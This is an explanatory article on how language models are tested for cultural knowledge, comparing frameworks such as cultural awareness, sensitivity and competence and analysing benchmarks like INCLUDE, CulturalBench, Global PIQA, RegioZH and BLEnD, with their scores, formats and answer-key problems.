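# Testing what language models know about cultures, and why these tests lag behind educational assessment

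## What is being tested when a language model is asked about a culture?

Cultural evaluation tests language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the customs, manners, food, festivals, history and values of particular societies. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models. They have built dozens of these benchmarks, largely because models learn mostly from English and Western text but have users all over the world. It can be hard to say what ability the scores measure, because researchers use the terms "cultural awareness", "cultural sensitivity" and "cultural competence" almost interchangeably.

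### An apology at work

To illustrate the problem, *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are from Japan and need help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work.

A useful reply needs some facts. Japanese business etiquette calls for the superior's family name and job title, and for the honorific forms known as *keigo*. Japanese writers usually leave out pronouns, but in an apology they may refer to themselves explicitly to show that they accept full responsibility. A reply also has to frame such facts sensibly. Japanese workplaces do value formality, but presenting this as a rule for every office, regardless of region or the age of its staff, turns it into a stereotype. The model also has to adapt to what the user says next. If the user answers that the colleague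 is an old friend and that everyone in their small firm uses first names, a model that keeps producing the stiff formula is no longer helping, even though its facts about Japan are still right.

A language model can have learned a cultural convention and still not apply it unless prompted. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) found this with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, which was asked to translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. When the prompt asked only for a translation, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a polite suffix. When a second prompt described the reader as a Japanese supervisor and asked for a respectful tone, without listing any rules of address, the model used family names, so it must already have learned the convention. Fifty native speakers rated the first set of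 translations 5.52 out of 7 for appropriateness and the second set 5.72. A third prompt, which spelled out the etiquette, reached 5.83. These differences are small and come from only five emails, and newer models have replaced GPT-4.5, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

### What a score can support

A test-maker who wanted to cover this ground would probably begin with the facts, because facts are easy to mark. One question might be how a junior employee at a Japanese company usually addresses a section chief in an email. A single question or task of this kind is an item. The answers that earn the mark, here the family name followed by the title, make up the answer key, and a model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the key. (What counts as one culture, and who settles the key, are problems of their own.)

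The construct is the ability the test-maker set out to measure, as distinct from the score. Validity is how far the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from that score, so a test can be valid for one conclusion but not for another. An accuracy of 95 per cent on forms of address would be good evidence that a model knows forms of address, weaker evidence that it can write a decent apology, and hardly any evidence that a company should trust it with Japanese correspondence.

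Nejadgholi and colleagues think that researchers have tended to test models on culture without first defining what they are measuring. They follow an argument by Hanna Wallach and colleagues that measurement should move from a loose background idea to a systematic definition, and only then to an instrument. Without that definition, developers can claim that two benchmarks both measure "cultural understanding" even if the benchmarks have little in common. Nejadgholi and colleagues concede that their reading of the literature is selective, but their examples of shifting terms are enough to show that comparing scores across benchmarks is risky.

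### Knowledge, competence and opinions

Cultural knowledge is knowledge of a particular group's practices, norms, products and shared meanings, while intercultural competence concerns dealings between groups. In *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome*, Deardorff (2004) asked a panel of specialists to agree on a definition of intercultural competence. The resulting definition was behaving and communicating effectively and appropriately in intercultural situations. "Effectively" means achieving objectives that people value, and "appropriately" means doing so without violating rules they value.

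The apology could call for either, because the user says where they come from but not where they work. If the office is in Osaka and the colleague is Japanese, the two share a culture, and the model has to know it well. If the office is in Toronto, an elaborate apology may baffle the colleague, and the model has to help the colleague understand the user.

People can know particular cultures well without being able to deal with cultural differences in general. Bennett (2025) points out in *The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity for Experiencing Otherness* that someone who grew up in two cultures may move easily in both and still be as ethnocentric as anyone else about a third. Most cultural benchmarks test knowledge of particular cultures, but a few recent ones aim to test how models handle differences between cultures. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural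 Differences?* (2025) uses scenarios such as food festivals and art exhibitions, and *CC-Mediation* (2026) is about mediating conflicts.

Value alignment is different again, because it concerns the opinions that a model expresses. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) gives examples of both factual questions and questions about values. One is where in Singapore the Merlion, a statue that is half lion and half fish, stands. Another, adapted from opinion surveys, is whether men on the whole make better business executives than women. The first has a correct answer, but researchers can only compare a model's answer to the second with the answers that some population gave. Researchers commonly give a model the survey questions of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, compute its scores on dimensions such as "power distance" (roughly, the acceptance of hierarchy), and compare them with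 his figures for each country.

Values are also harder to observe than facts, according to *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), because communities and individuals may apply the same value differently. Even if a model's stated values match a culture's, its behavior may not. Tenzer and colleagues point out that a model might endorse steep hierarchy in a questionnaire and then write a blunt email to a boss.

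### Awareness, sensitivity and competence

For their own definition, Nejadgholi and colleagues turn to three models of how people manage cultural difference.

Bennett's 1986 model describes six stages in how people perceive other cultures. In denial, they barely notice other cultures. In defence, they notice them but usually consider their own superior. In minimisation, they play down the differences, believing everyone is alike underneath. Acceptance begins when they see their own culture as one among several. In adaptation, they can deliberately shift their perspective and behaviour, and in integration this shifting has become part of who they are.

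Cultural intelligence, a concept from management research, has four dimensions: knowledge of norms and practices (cognitive), awareness and control of one's own assumptions (metacognitive), the drive to engage with other cultures (motivational), and a flexible repertoire of words, tone and gesture (behavioural). Ang, Van Dyne and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural Intelligence*, developed a 20-item questionnaire to measure it and tested what each dimension predicted. Students who reported more cultural knowledge judged cross-cultural cases somewhat better, but the correlations were weak, 0.21 in an American sample and 0.12 in a Singaporean one. Behavioural flexibility, but not knowledge, predicted how well people adapted to a new setting and how well they did their jobs there.

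That is suggestive for anyone who relies on knowledge tests, but only up to a point, because the questionnaire records what people say they know and does not test it. *A Bi-Factor Theory of the Four-Factor Model of Cultural Intelligence* (Rockstuhl and Van Dyne, 2018) pooled 199 samples with 44,155 people and again supported the broader idea that the dimensions have different effects.

The remaining model, Deardorff's, starts from attitudes (respect, openness, curiosity), moves through knowledge and skills to an inner change of outlook, and ends in effective and appropriate behaviour. Of the 22 components that her 20 experts accepted, culture-specific knowledge, meaning particular facts about a host country, received the lowest average rating, 2.9 out of 4. A deep understanding of culture, including one's own, received 3.6. Many benchmark items contain something close to the particular facts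 that the experts rated lowest.

Nejadgholi and colleagues removed the parts of these models that concern a person's inner life: the motivational dimension of cultural intelligence, and the attitudes and change of outlook in Deardorff's model. They argue that crediting a program with motives would be anthropomorphism, and earlier research suggests that language models have no stable moral stance. They kept what can be observed in text. Bennett's stages therefore become ways of writing, so "our way is more advanced" counts as defence whether or not the model feels superior.

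The result is a taxonomy with three levels:

- **Cultural awareness** is the accurate retrieval of information about practices, norms and histories, without inventing customs or merging distinct groups.
- **Cultural sensitivity** is the stance of the model's first reply: whose perspective it treats as normal, and whether its wording ranks one culture above another.
- **Cultural competence** is adjustment over several turns, as the user reveals more.

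Each level needs its own kind of test. Question-and-answer benchmarks are enough to test awareness, while testing sensitivity requires experts to annotate single replies for tone and framing. To test competence, evaluators have to stage a conversation. In one example, a user of a school chatbot asks why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. After the first answer, the user adds that their own community relies on herbal remedies and rituals, and that some people there feel dismissed by modern medicine. Graders then check whether the next reply takes this into account.

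Some of the theorists who study people would probably object to what the taxonomy leaves out. Bennett insists that his stages describe a way of perceiving, which he separates from knowledge, skill and competence. A person can skilfully imitate another culture's behaviour while looking down on that culture. 19 of the 20 experts on Deardorff's panel also held that assessment involves more than observable performance.

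Still, the behavioural reading has some support. Bennett reports that observers with minimal training were highly consistent when they sorted interview statements by stage, so the stages do show in language. The user who needs an apology also depends on the text alone. The main weakness of the reading seems to be generalisation. Bennett's theory holds that a person who has learned to shift perspective can potentially do so in any culture, because the capacity is general. The behavioural reading leaves out perception and so loses this reason to expect transfer. A model's tactful answer about Japan is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle Malawi.

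Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge a further gap. The three human models grew out of work with expatriates, students and employees, so they mostly describe an outsider coping with somebody else's culture, whereas a Japanese user in Osaka wants help with their own.

### Sensing, scoping and fluency

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) starts earlier, when the request arrives. It defines cultural sensing as detecting whether culture bears on a request, as it does for a question about a typical breakfast but not for one about the boiling point of water. Cultural scoping is working out which culture is relevant, from a place name, the language, a word such as "flat" for a home, or the earlier conversation. If these cues are not enough, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity and not assume a Western setting.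 For instance, if a user asks how best to disagree with their boss in a meeting, a good model first finds out where they work. It might then recommend open, factual debate to someone in a Dutch office, and an indirect approach or a private conversation to someone in a Japanese one. The apology with no stated workplace poses the same scoping problem.

Cultural fluency is the quality of a model's answer, and it has three parts. Epistemic fidelity is accurate and broad knowledge. Representational richness is the ability to show variety, for example by including both parathas in the north and idli and dosa in the south in a description of breakfast in India. Pragmatic proficiency is the ability to fit content, tone and register to the occasion. A model needs this ability to translate "no worries" for a formal Japanese business email, where a literal translation would be out of place. Dev and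 colleagues compare the rising difficulty of these parts to Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals.

They also distinguish two kinds of evidence. For knowledge-based indicators, evaluators compare an answer with an outside source, such as a record of what a national holiday commemorates. For perception-based indicators, people judge whether an answer is appropriate, so the choice of raters is critical. A panel from the dominant culture may call an answer fluent even when it means little to the community in question.

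### How far a question about facts can reach

Both frameworks are proposals, and neither comes with scores for any model. Both cover only observable behaviour and treat factual knowledge as one part of a larger construct. The table shows roughly how their parts correspond.

| What the model has to do | Nejadgholi and colleagues | Dev and colleagues | What a factual question can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
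| Notice that culture matters | No separate level | Sensing | Little, if the question names a country |
| Work out whose culture matters | No separate level | Scoping | Little, for the same reason |
| Get the facts right | Awareness | Epistemic fidelity | Most of it |
| Show variety within a group | Awareness and sensitivity | Representational richness | Knowledge of the variety, but not whether the model mentions it unprompted |
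| Avoid ranking cultures | Sensitivity | No separate part | Recognition of a biased statement, at best |
| Suit tone and wording to the reader | Sensitivity and competence | Pragmatic proficiency | The rule, but not its use |
| Revise as the conversation continues | Competence | No separate part, though earlier turns help with scoping | Nothing |

The Google framework has no separate measure of whether a model repairs a mistake two replies later. The Canadian taxonomy has no level for working out which culture is at issue, although Nejadgholi and colleagues do say that the ability to spot a culture-specific norm and obtain missing information is understudied.

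They also classify stereotypes differently. The taxonomy treats a stereotype mainly as a fault of framing, while Dev and colleagues treat it as a lack of richness, a failure to show enough of the culture. If a model portrayed Mexico City as dangerous and fond of spicy food, a grader might deduct marks for condescension under the taxonomy and for omitting the city's art and history under Dev and colleagues' scheme. A developer would fix these two faults in different ways.

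A question with a fixed answer works well for testing awareness and epistemic fidelity, but is much less useful for testing anything else. The item about the section chief names both the country and the topic, so the test-maker has already done the sensing and the scoping. Even a question about conduct may test only knowledge. To test "norm adherence", Dev and colleagues suggest a case in which Chris leaves food on his plate at a dinner party in Brazil, and the model has to say whether this was acceptable. This tests whether the model can judge Chris by a local norm, but not whether it follows such norms in its own responses. A model could judge Chris correctly and still greet a Japanese supervisor by first name, as GPT-4.5 did until the prompt described the reader.

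## What do the existing benchmarks ask, and how well do models do?

Most cultural benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) reviews the benchmarks for Arabic and concludes that almost all of them test for a correct answer, a safe response or a match with an automated evaluator.

The benchmarks differ in where their questions come from. Some researchers collect existing exam questions, while others ask people to write new ones about places they know. BLEnD, for instance, draws on residents' answers about everyday life, and NormAd uses short stories about social norms. The source of the questions largely determines how obscure the facts are, which affects the scores.

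### Local examinations

Countries already test their own people on local matters through school, professional licensing and driving exams. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 multiple-choice questions of this kind from 52 countries for *INCLUDE*. They extracted 118,606 from the original exams, with native speakers correcting the errors, and took the rest from existing collections in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. The questions cover 44 languages and keep their original wording, which avoids the odd phrasing of translated tests.

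Only 16.4 per cent of the questions collected for INCLUDE come from examinations that the team classed as cultural, such as Armenian history. Another 18.8 per cent concern local laws, licences and procedures, and 30.4 per cent concern subjects such as business, where the right answer may depend on the country. The remaining 34.4 per cent, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, have the same answer everywhere. The team labelled whole examinations, so even a very general question in an Armenian history paper counts as cultural. To test models, the team drew a smaller set of 22,635 questions, with at most 500 per language from regional subjects and 50 from the sciences. An INCLUDE score therefore shows roughly how well a model would do in local examinations, which are only partly about culture.

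The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got about 77 per cent right, or 79 per cent when the prompt told it to reason step by step. Among the questions that depend on a region, it did worst on the cultural ones. That comparison is weak by itself because some subjects are harder than others. Comparing national history with world history is fairer, since many countries set exams in both. On 11,148 history questions, GPT-4o did better on world history in every language except Telugu. The model could evidently read these languages and answer history questions, so it probably knew less about local history, although exams on national history may also go into finer detail.

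### Questions from people who know the culture

Exams rarely cover what people in a country pick up without lessons. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked contributors for scenarios from their own lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each scenario into a question with four options. Contributors then tried the question on a model and revised it to make it harder, for instance by negating it. Five people from the country or region answered each question and could choose more than one option. The team kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 of more than 3,000. These questions cover 45 countries and regions, and topics from food to greetings.

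CulturalBench has two formats. In the easy format, a model picks one of four options. In the hard format, it judges each option separately as true or false, and it earns the mark only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, scored 89.6 per cent in the easy format, close to the human baseline of 92.4 per cent, which is the score that people from the culture get on the same items. In the hard format, o1 scored only 61.4 per cent, which was still the highest score among 29 models.

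Chiu and colleagues report the same human score for both formats, which suggests that it comes from the people who checked the questions. If so, it somewhat overstates human performance, because the team had already removed the questions on which those people disagreed.

Models had particular trouble when several answers were right. One question asks which utensil Chinese people usually use. Chopsticks are the obvious answer, but a spoon may also be right, depending on the dish. In the hard format, models averaged 49.6 per cent on questions with one right answer and 20.9 per cent on questions with several. The gap was 45.5 points for o1 but only 6.1 points for people. Only 142 questions have several right answers, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the difference is large. Chiu and colleagues think models settle on the most typical answer and miss the others. Such a model could identify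 a culture's best-known custom and still give users a narrow picture of that culture.

Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*, studied a single region in more depth. To build their benchmark, ArabCulture, they hired two people from each of 13 Arab countries. All 26 had lived in their country for at least ten years and had parents from there. Each wrote 150 items on subjects such as food, weddings, death and parenting. An item consists of a sentence and three possible continuations, all grammatical and logical, but only one of which fits the country's customs. *Measuring cultural commonsense in the Arabic-speaking world with a new benchmark* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the project, gives the example of a wedding, where guests may sit on the floor and eat with their hands in some cultures but not in others.

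The two writers from each country then answered each other's items, and the team discarded any they got wrong. The final set has 3,482 items in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arab countries share. Sadallah and colleagues put human performance at 100 per cent, but the discarding rule guarantees that score, so it hardly counts as a measurement.

GPT-4o scored 88.5 per cent on ArabCulture, and 90.0 per cent when the prompt named the region and country. The best model with downloadable weights, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored about 80 per cent. Models designed for Arabic did not consistently beat general multilingual ones. According to MBZUAI, models scored around 90 per cent on questions about Jordan and did worse on Lebanon and Tunisia. This may be because the Jordanian items are less distinctive. Annotators judged only 5.9 per cent of them to be specific to Jordan,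 compared with 38.8 per cent of the Lebanese items and 31.8 per cent of the Tunisian ones. A model could therefore answer most of the questions about Jordan by knowing the customs of the wider region.

*Global PIQA* (Chang and Arnett, 2025) covers far more languages (116 varieties) with fewer items in each (100). Chang and Arnett recruited 335 researchers from 65 countries to write questions in their own languages in return for co-authorship. Each item describes a practical situation and offers two solutions. The writers had to choose facts that an average native speaker would probably know. A Yoruba question asks whether to thin palm oil before cooking by heating it slightly or by adding cold water, and a Vietnamese one asks whether the country's water puppets are made of paper or wood.

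About 60 per cent of the items refer to local foods, customs or other features of a culture. The rest are closer to tests of general practical knowledge, written in a local language. Even the palm oil question is fairly easy for anyone who can read Yoruba and knows how fats behave, whereas the puppet question requires some knowledge of Vietnam.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the first round of tests, scored 91.7 per cent overall. It averaged 95.6 per cent on Western European languages and 80.2 per cent on Sub-Saharan African languages. Each question has only two options, so guessing alone would earn 50 per cent, and the gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in scores. If a model knows some answers and guesses the others, a score of 95.6 per cent means it knows about 91 per cent of the answers, and a score of 80.2 per cent means it knows about 60 per cent.

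In seven languages, no model reached 80 per cent. The best scores were 60 per cent in Ekpeye, 63 in Manipuri, 64 in Urhobo, 66 in Burushaski, 68 in Lingala, 71 in Idoma and 74 in Chakavian. Four of these are African languages, while Manipuri comes from India, Burushaski from Pakistan and Chakavian from Croatia. With only 100 items per language, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine or ten points, so the best result in Ekpeye is barely distinguishable from guessing.

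### Regional differences within Chinese

A benchmark with only one set of questions per language can hide differences between the places where people speak that language. For *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 2,607 questions about Chinese as people use it in mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In one item, somebody remembers ordering a cup of "kick ball" at the coffee shop as a child, and the model has to pick out the replies that misunderstand this. In Singapore and Malaysia, "kick ball" can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink, so a reply about a child playing football in the coffee shop is a misunderstanding. A mainland item tests the phrase "planting grass", slang for making someone want a product. Several options can be right, and a model earns the mark only if it selects exactly the right set.

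Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models and emphasise the gap of 29.4 points between the average scores for Taiwan and Singapore. However, the average includes some small, older models that did badly almost everywhere. The best score in each region gives a different picture:

| Region | Average of 11 models | Best model | Local people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 83.4% |
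| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% (GPT-5.1) | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% (GPT-5.1) | 79.5% |

In four of the five regions, the best model scores within five points of local people. Hong Kong is hard for most models, partly because its items contain a lot of Cantonese, but DeepSeek's model almost matches the human score there. The exception is Singapore, where the best model trails local people by about 22 points. SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, answered only 36.9 per cent of the Singaporean questions correctly.

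Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. Zheng and colleagues asked one of the Chinese models, GLM-4-32B, to explain the local terms in the questions. It correctly explained about half of the terms in the mainland questions it had answered wrongly, so it seems to have had trouble combining what it knew. They also told five models to answer as a regional expert, which raised accuracy in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region, although the average gain was less than four points in every region. A hint in the prompt had also helped GPT-4.5 with the Japanese emails.

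### Scores in 2026

Some developers now publish INCLUDE and Global PIQA scores when they release a model. Alibaba Cloud did so for Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and listed competing models alongside it:

| Model | INCLUDE | Global PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 87.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 86.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 85.6% | 89.8% |
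| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking (Alibaba) | 82.3% | 86.0% |

A company's comparison of its own models with its rivals' calls for some caution, although Alibaba's models do not score highest here. In LLM Stats' *Global PIQA* ranking from May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro still led with 93.4 per cent. All of these models now have successors, so today's best scores are probably higher.

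The best score on INCLUDE has risen by more than ten points since GPT-4o in 2024. Small models have improved too. Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download, scores 81.6 per cent, which is higher than GPT-4o's score. Scores on Global PIQA had less room to rise. The best models are now within about two points of the human average of 95.1 per cent, although Chang and Arnett obtained that average from informal tests in just 12 languages.

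Other laboratories have chosen different tests. Anthropic describes the multilingual evaluations in its February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the first it has included in a system card. Tests in its system cards include Global MMLU, an exam-style test in 42 languages, and MILU, a test in Indian languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page covers newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and gives each Global MMLU score as a percentage of the same model's English score. A customer can use these percentages to see how much worse a model performs in Swahili, but can learn little from them about what it knows of life in Kenya. OpenAI has built its own test of Indian culture, IndQA.

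Alibaba's table of eight multilingual tests does not include CulturalBench or ArabCulture. The scores given above for those two come from 2024 models, so we cannot conclude from them that today's models still fail 39 per cent of the hard CulturalBench questions.

In a research competition, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), systems scored very differently on the same questions about everyday life. The leading team scored between 94.2 per cent, on questions in Hausa about Nigeria, and 100 per cent, on questions about China. Three other teams scored between about 25 and 79 per cent on the same sets of questions. Teams submit whole systems, which can include much more than the model itself, so the leading team's result is weak evidence of what any model knows from memory. For every country with questions in both English and the local language, that team's scores in the two languages were also identical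 to the decimal, perhaps because its system had linked the two versions of each question.

### Why some tests look nearly solved

The percentages are hard to compare because the tasks are so different, as are the scores that guessing would earn.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score from guessing | Human score | Best score at first release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE | Pick one of four options | 25% | – | 79.0% |
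| CulturalBench, easy | Pick one of four options | 25% | 92.4% | 89.6% |
| CulturalBench, hard | Judge four options correctly | 6.25% | 92.4% | 61.4% |
| ArabCulture | Pick one of three continuations | 33.3% | 100%, by design | 90.0% |
| Global PIQA | Pick one of two solutions | 50% | 95.1%, in 12 languages | 91.7% |
| RegioZH | Select exactly the right options | Varies | 78.1–85.6% by region | 57.7–81.9% by region |

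**Format** probably matters most. The two versions of CulturalBench contain the same facts, but o1 scored 28 points lower on the hard one. Chiu and colleagues argue that the easy version lets models guess by association. To show this, they used a program that represents the meaning of words as numbers, and chose the option closest in meaning to the country's name. This got 40.4 per cent of the questions right without using the question itself, compared with the 25 per cent expected from chance.

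They conclude that the hard version is the more accurate test of knowledge. This is only partly convincing, because some of the drop comes from requiring all four judgements to be right. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 88.5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It will then get all four right about 61 per cent of the time, which is o1's score. Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, but the example shows that a score of 61 per cent on the hard version does not mean the model doesn't know 39 per cent of the customs.

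How researchers read off an answer can matter just as much. On ArabCulture, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 80.1 per cent when it chose between lettered options, but 40.1 per cent, not far above chance, when Sadallah and colleagues instead checked which continuation the model gave the highest probability. When Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-4o on INCLUDE, it sometimes explained the background before answering, and a short limit on reply length cut the answer off, so its score understated what it knew. Raising the limit from 50 to 512 tokens (word fragments) added 3.1 points on average, but 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian.

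**The obscurity of the facts** also affects scores. Global PIQA covers things that most native speakers know, while most of them would fail parts of INCLUDE. On INCLUDE's Greek questions, GPT-4o averaged 71.3 per cent overall but only 54.1 per cent on those for medical licences. Still, facts that are obscure to people may be familiar to a model. On RegioZH, models did relatively well in fields with standardised language, such as law and government services, and worse on food, social life and transport. This is probably because governments put their rules in writing, while few people write down what everyone around them already knows.

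The same question can be harder for a model in one language than in another. CulturalBench is entirely in English, because Chiu and colleagues wanted to compare knowledge of different cultures without penalising models for reading some languages badly. Global PIQA tests reading ability and cultural knowledge together, so a low score in Ekpeye could mean that a model cannot read Ekpeye, does not know how its speakers live, or both. Chang and Arnett were planning a second set of questions, with the same content in every language, to help separate these causes.

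The SemEval results suggest that asking questions in the local language instead of English can raise or lower accuracy. One team, GUIR, got 25.2 per cent of the questions about Ethiopia right in Amharic and 37.4 per cent in English. For China, it got 71.4 per cent right in Chinese and 62.2 per cent in English. English probably helps when a system reads the local language poorly, but a system that reads it well may recognise the local names for things more easily than their translations. Another team did better in Amharic than in English, so the pattern is not universal.

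**The selection of items** can make a test harder or easier. CulturalBench's contributors revised their questions to trip up a model, so the benchmark was bound to be difficult for models of that generation, but it may be less difficult for later models with different weaknesses. Researchers also remove questions on which people disagree, which raises the human score and can make the gap between people and models look larger than it would on an ordinary sample of questions.

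### Languages and places with little coverage

People speak around 7,000 languages, so even the 116 varieties in Global PIQA are a small sample. The languages that benchmarks leave out also tend to have little text online, and models probably do worst in them. The average score on the tested languages therefore probably overestimates how well models would do across all the world's languages.

Coverage of a country can also be thin. CulturalBench has about 38 questions per country or region, and contributors chose what to write about. Fourteen of the Italian questions, nearly 39 per cent, are about food, so Italy's score depends heavily on that one topic. In some places, Chiu and colleagues struggled to find enough people to check the questions. The platform they used for recruitment had fewer than 30 active participants from Bangladesh, a country of more than 170 million people. Across the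 models they compared, average scores in the hard format ranged from 57.9 per cent for North America to 37.8 per cent for the Middle East, with South America and Eastern Europe at 41.5 per cent. They suspect that models were trained on less text from the regions with low scores.

Models do not necessarily do better on questions about the region where they were developed. On Western Europe, the large model from the French company Mistral scored 44.6 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 56.2 per cent. Two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, also scored slightly below GPT-4o on East Asia, but the questions were in English, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

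ArabCulture covers 13 countries with about 82 per cent of the Arab world's population, but it leaves out Iraq, Oman and Kuwait, among others. It also leaves out the dialects that people speak at home. A follow-up, ArabCulture-Dialogue, adds 13 dialects. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* reports that models could recognise the right answer in a dialect but were largely unable to produce it in that dialect.

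Most of these benchmarks also treat each country as having a single culture. Chiu and colleagues noticed the problem when British participants could not answer questions about Welsh customs. They had people living in Wales recheck such questions, but the platform let them select participants below the country level only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Even RegioZH, which is meant to show variety within a language, has one group of questions for all of mainland China, and Zheng and colleagues warn that its question writers may overrepresent city dwellers or particular generations.

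Most of these gaps don't show in the headline scores. If a model scored 65 per cent in the seven weakest varieties in Global PIQA and 95 per cent in all the others, its overall score would be about 93 per cent, almost exactly what the best models now score. A speaker of Lingala or Manipuri could not tell from that figure whether the model would be useful to them.

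## How can a cultural question have a correct answer?

An accuracy score is only as reliable as its answer key, and for many cultural questions it is unclear what the key should contain. Researchers can look up the date of a national holiday, but they have to ask people which street food Mexicans like best or how late a dinner guest may arrive, and people give different answers.

### Four kinds of question

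Cultural benchmarks contain at least four kinds of question, and "correct" means something different in each.

Some questions are about documented facts, so an outside record determines the correct answer regardless of what people believe. Kirk Douglas played the lead in the 1960 film *Spartacus*, and a test should mark that answer correct even if most people remember Richard Burton in the role.

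Other questions concern a common practice, such as when people usually leave work. A large enough survey could establish the answer, but the answer would be a fact about how common each practice is. Several answers can be right at once, some more so than others, and how common each one is can change within a few years.

Norms usually depend on the situation. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of dinner guests in Egypt, who leave a little food on the plate to show appreciation. The rule hardly applies to someone eating alone at home. An answer about a norm is correct if people from the culture would judge the act the same way in that situation. If the question leaves out the situation, it may not have a correct answer.

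Finally, some questions concern a contested value, such as whether mothers should do most of the childcare. People in any country disagree about this, so a test can only measure knowledge of how opinion divides. A small change in wording can turn a question about a practice ("Who does most of the childcare?") into one about a value ("Who should do most of the childcare?"). Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) told the question writers for *BLEnD* not to ask who "bears more responsibility" for children at home, because the topic invites stereotypes. The wording is also ambiguous, since it could refer to either the practice or the value.

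### Counting local answers

BLEnD covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions, and its answer key comes from counting local people's answers. At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Myung and colleagues removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country. This left 500 questions, such as what preschool children commonly have as a snack. Native speakers translated them into the local languages.

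For each place, the team then collected answers to every question from five people. These were native speakers who had spent more than half their lives there, although most of the North Korean participants had not. Each person could give up to three short answers. The team told them that no answer was correct or incorrect, but did not allow answers that described variation. For example, when asked what time people leave work, they could answer "18:00", but not that some people leave at 5:30 and others at 6:00. If someone did not know, the team asked somebody else. Reviewers from each country then removed nonsensical answers and merged different wordings of the same answer.

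On average, 3.16 of the five people gave the most common answer. Agreement varied a lot between questions and places, as the answers to a question about family reunions show:

| Country or region | Holidays on which families reunite (votes out of five) |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Christmas (5) |
| South Korea | Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival (5); Lunar New Year (5) |
| United States | Thanksgiving (4); Christmas (2) |
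| Northern Nigeria | Eid (4); Christmas (3) |
| Ethiopia | Easter (2); Ramadan (1); others |

Myung and colleagues made two tests from these answers. In the short-answer test, a model's response counts as correct if it contains an answer that any of the five people gave. For American street food, hot dogs, which four people named, and tacos, which one person named, both count.

In the multiple-choice test, the right option is the answer with the most votes, and the wrong options are mostly popular answers from other countries. The team used GPT-4 to exclude any wrong option that resembled an answer from the country being tested. A model would therefore never have to choose between Easter and Ramadan for Ethiopia, though it might have to choose between Easter and Thanksgiving. This is a clever way to handle an imprecise answer key, because the right option only has to fit Ethiopia better than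 the three wrong options do. But the test can detect only fairly crude confusions between countries.

Local people can agree on an answer and still produce a poor answer key, because they may all have answered a slightly different question from the one the model is asked. For street food in Algeria, four of the five people said couscous, and other answers included traditional dishes such as chakhchoukha. The Arabic version of the question asks about "popular" or traditional dishes, not food sold in the street. A model that is asked the English question and names a real Algerian street snack could be marked wrong.

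GPT-4, the best model overall when BLEnD came out, got 83.2 per cent of the short-answer questions right for the United States. For Ethiopia, it got 25.9 per cent right in Amharic and 46.0 per cent in English. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are mainly useful for judging the answer key.

### Putting the norm in the question

Counting works less well for etiquette, where the answer changes with the situation. Rao and colleagues therefore wrote the situation into each question. They took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site, and had GPT-4 turn them into short stories that contain no place names. After several rounds of checks, 2,633 stories remained. Each ends with a question about whether a character's behaviour was acceptable. The answer is "yes" if the character follows a norm of the country, "no" if they break one, and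 "neutral" if they do neither.

The model gets each story with one of three amounts of context. In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand. The context may be only the country, which is India. It may be the country plus a general value, "hygiene in dining", or it may be the rule itself, which is to avoid eating with the left hand.

| Context | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | – |
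| Country and value | 59–63% | 91.6%, on 36 stories from three countries |
| Rule | 87.6% (GPT-4) | 95.6%, on 480 stories |

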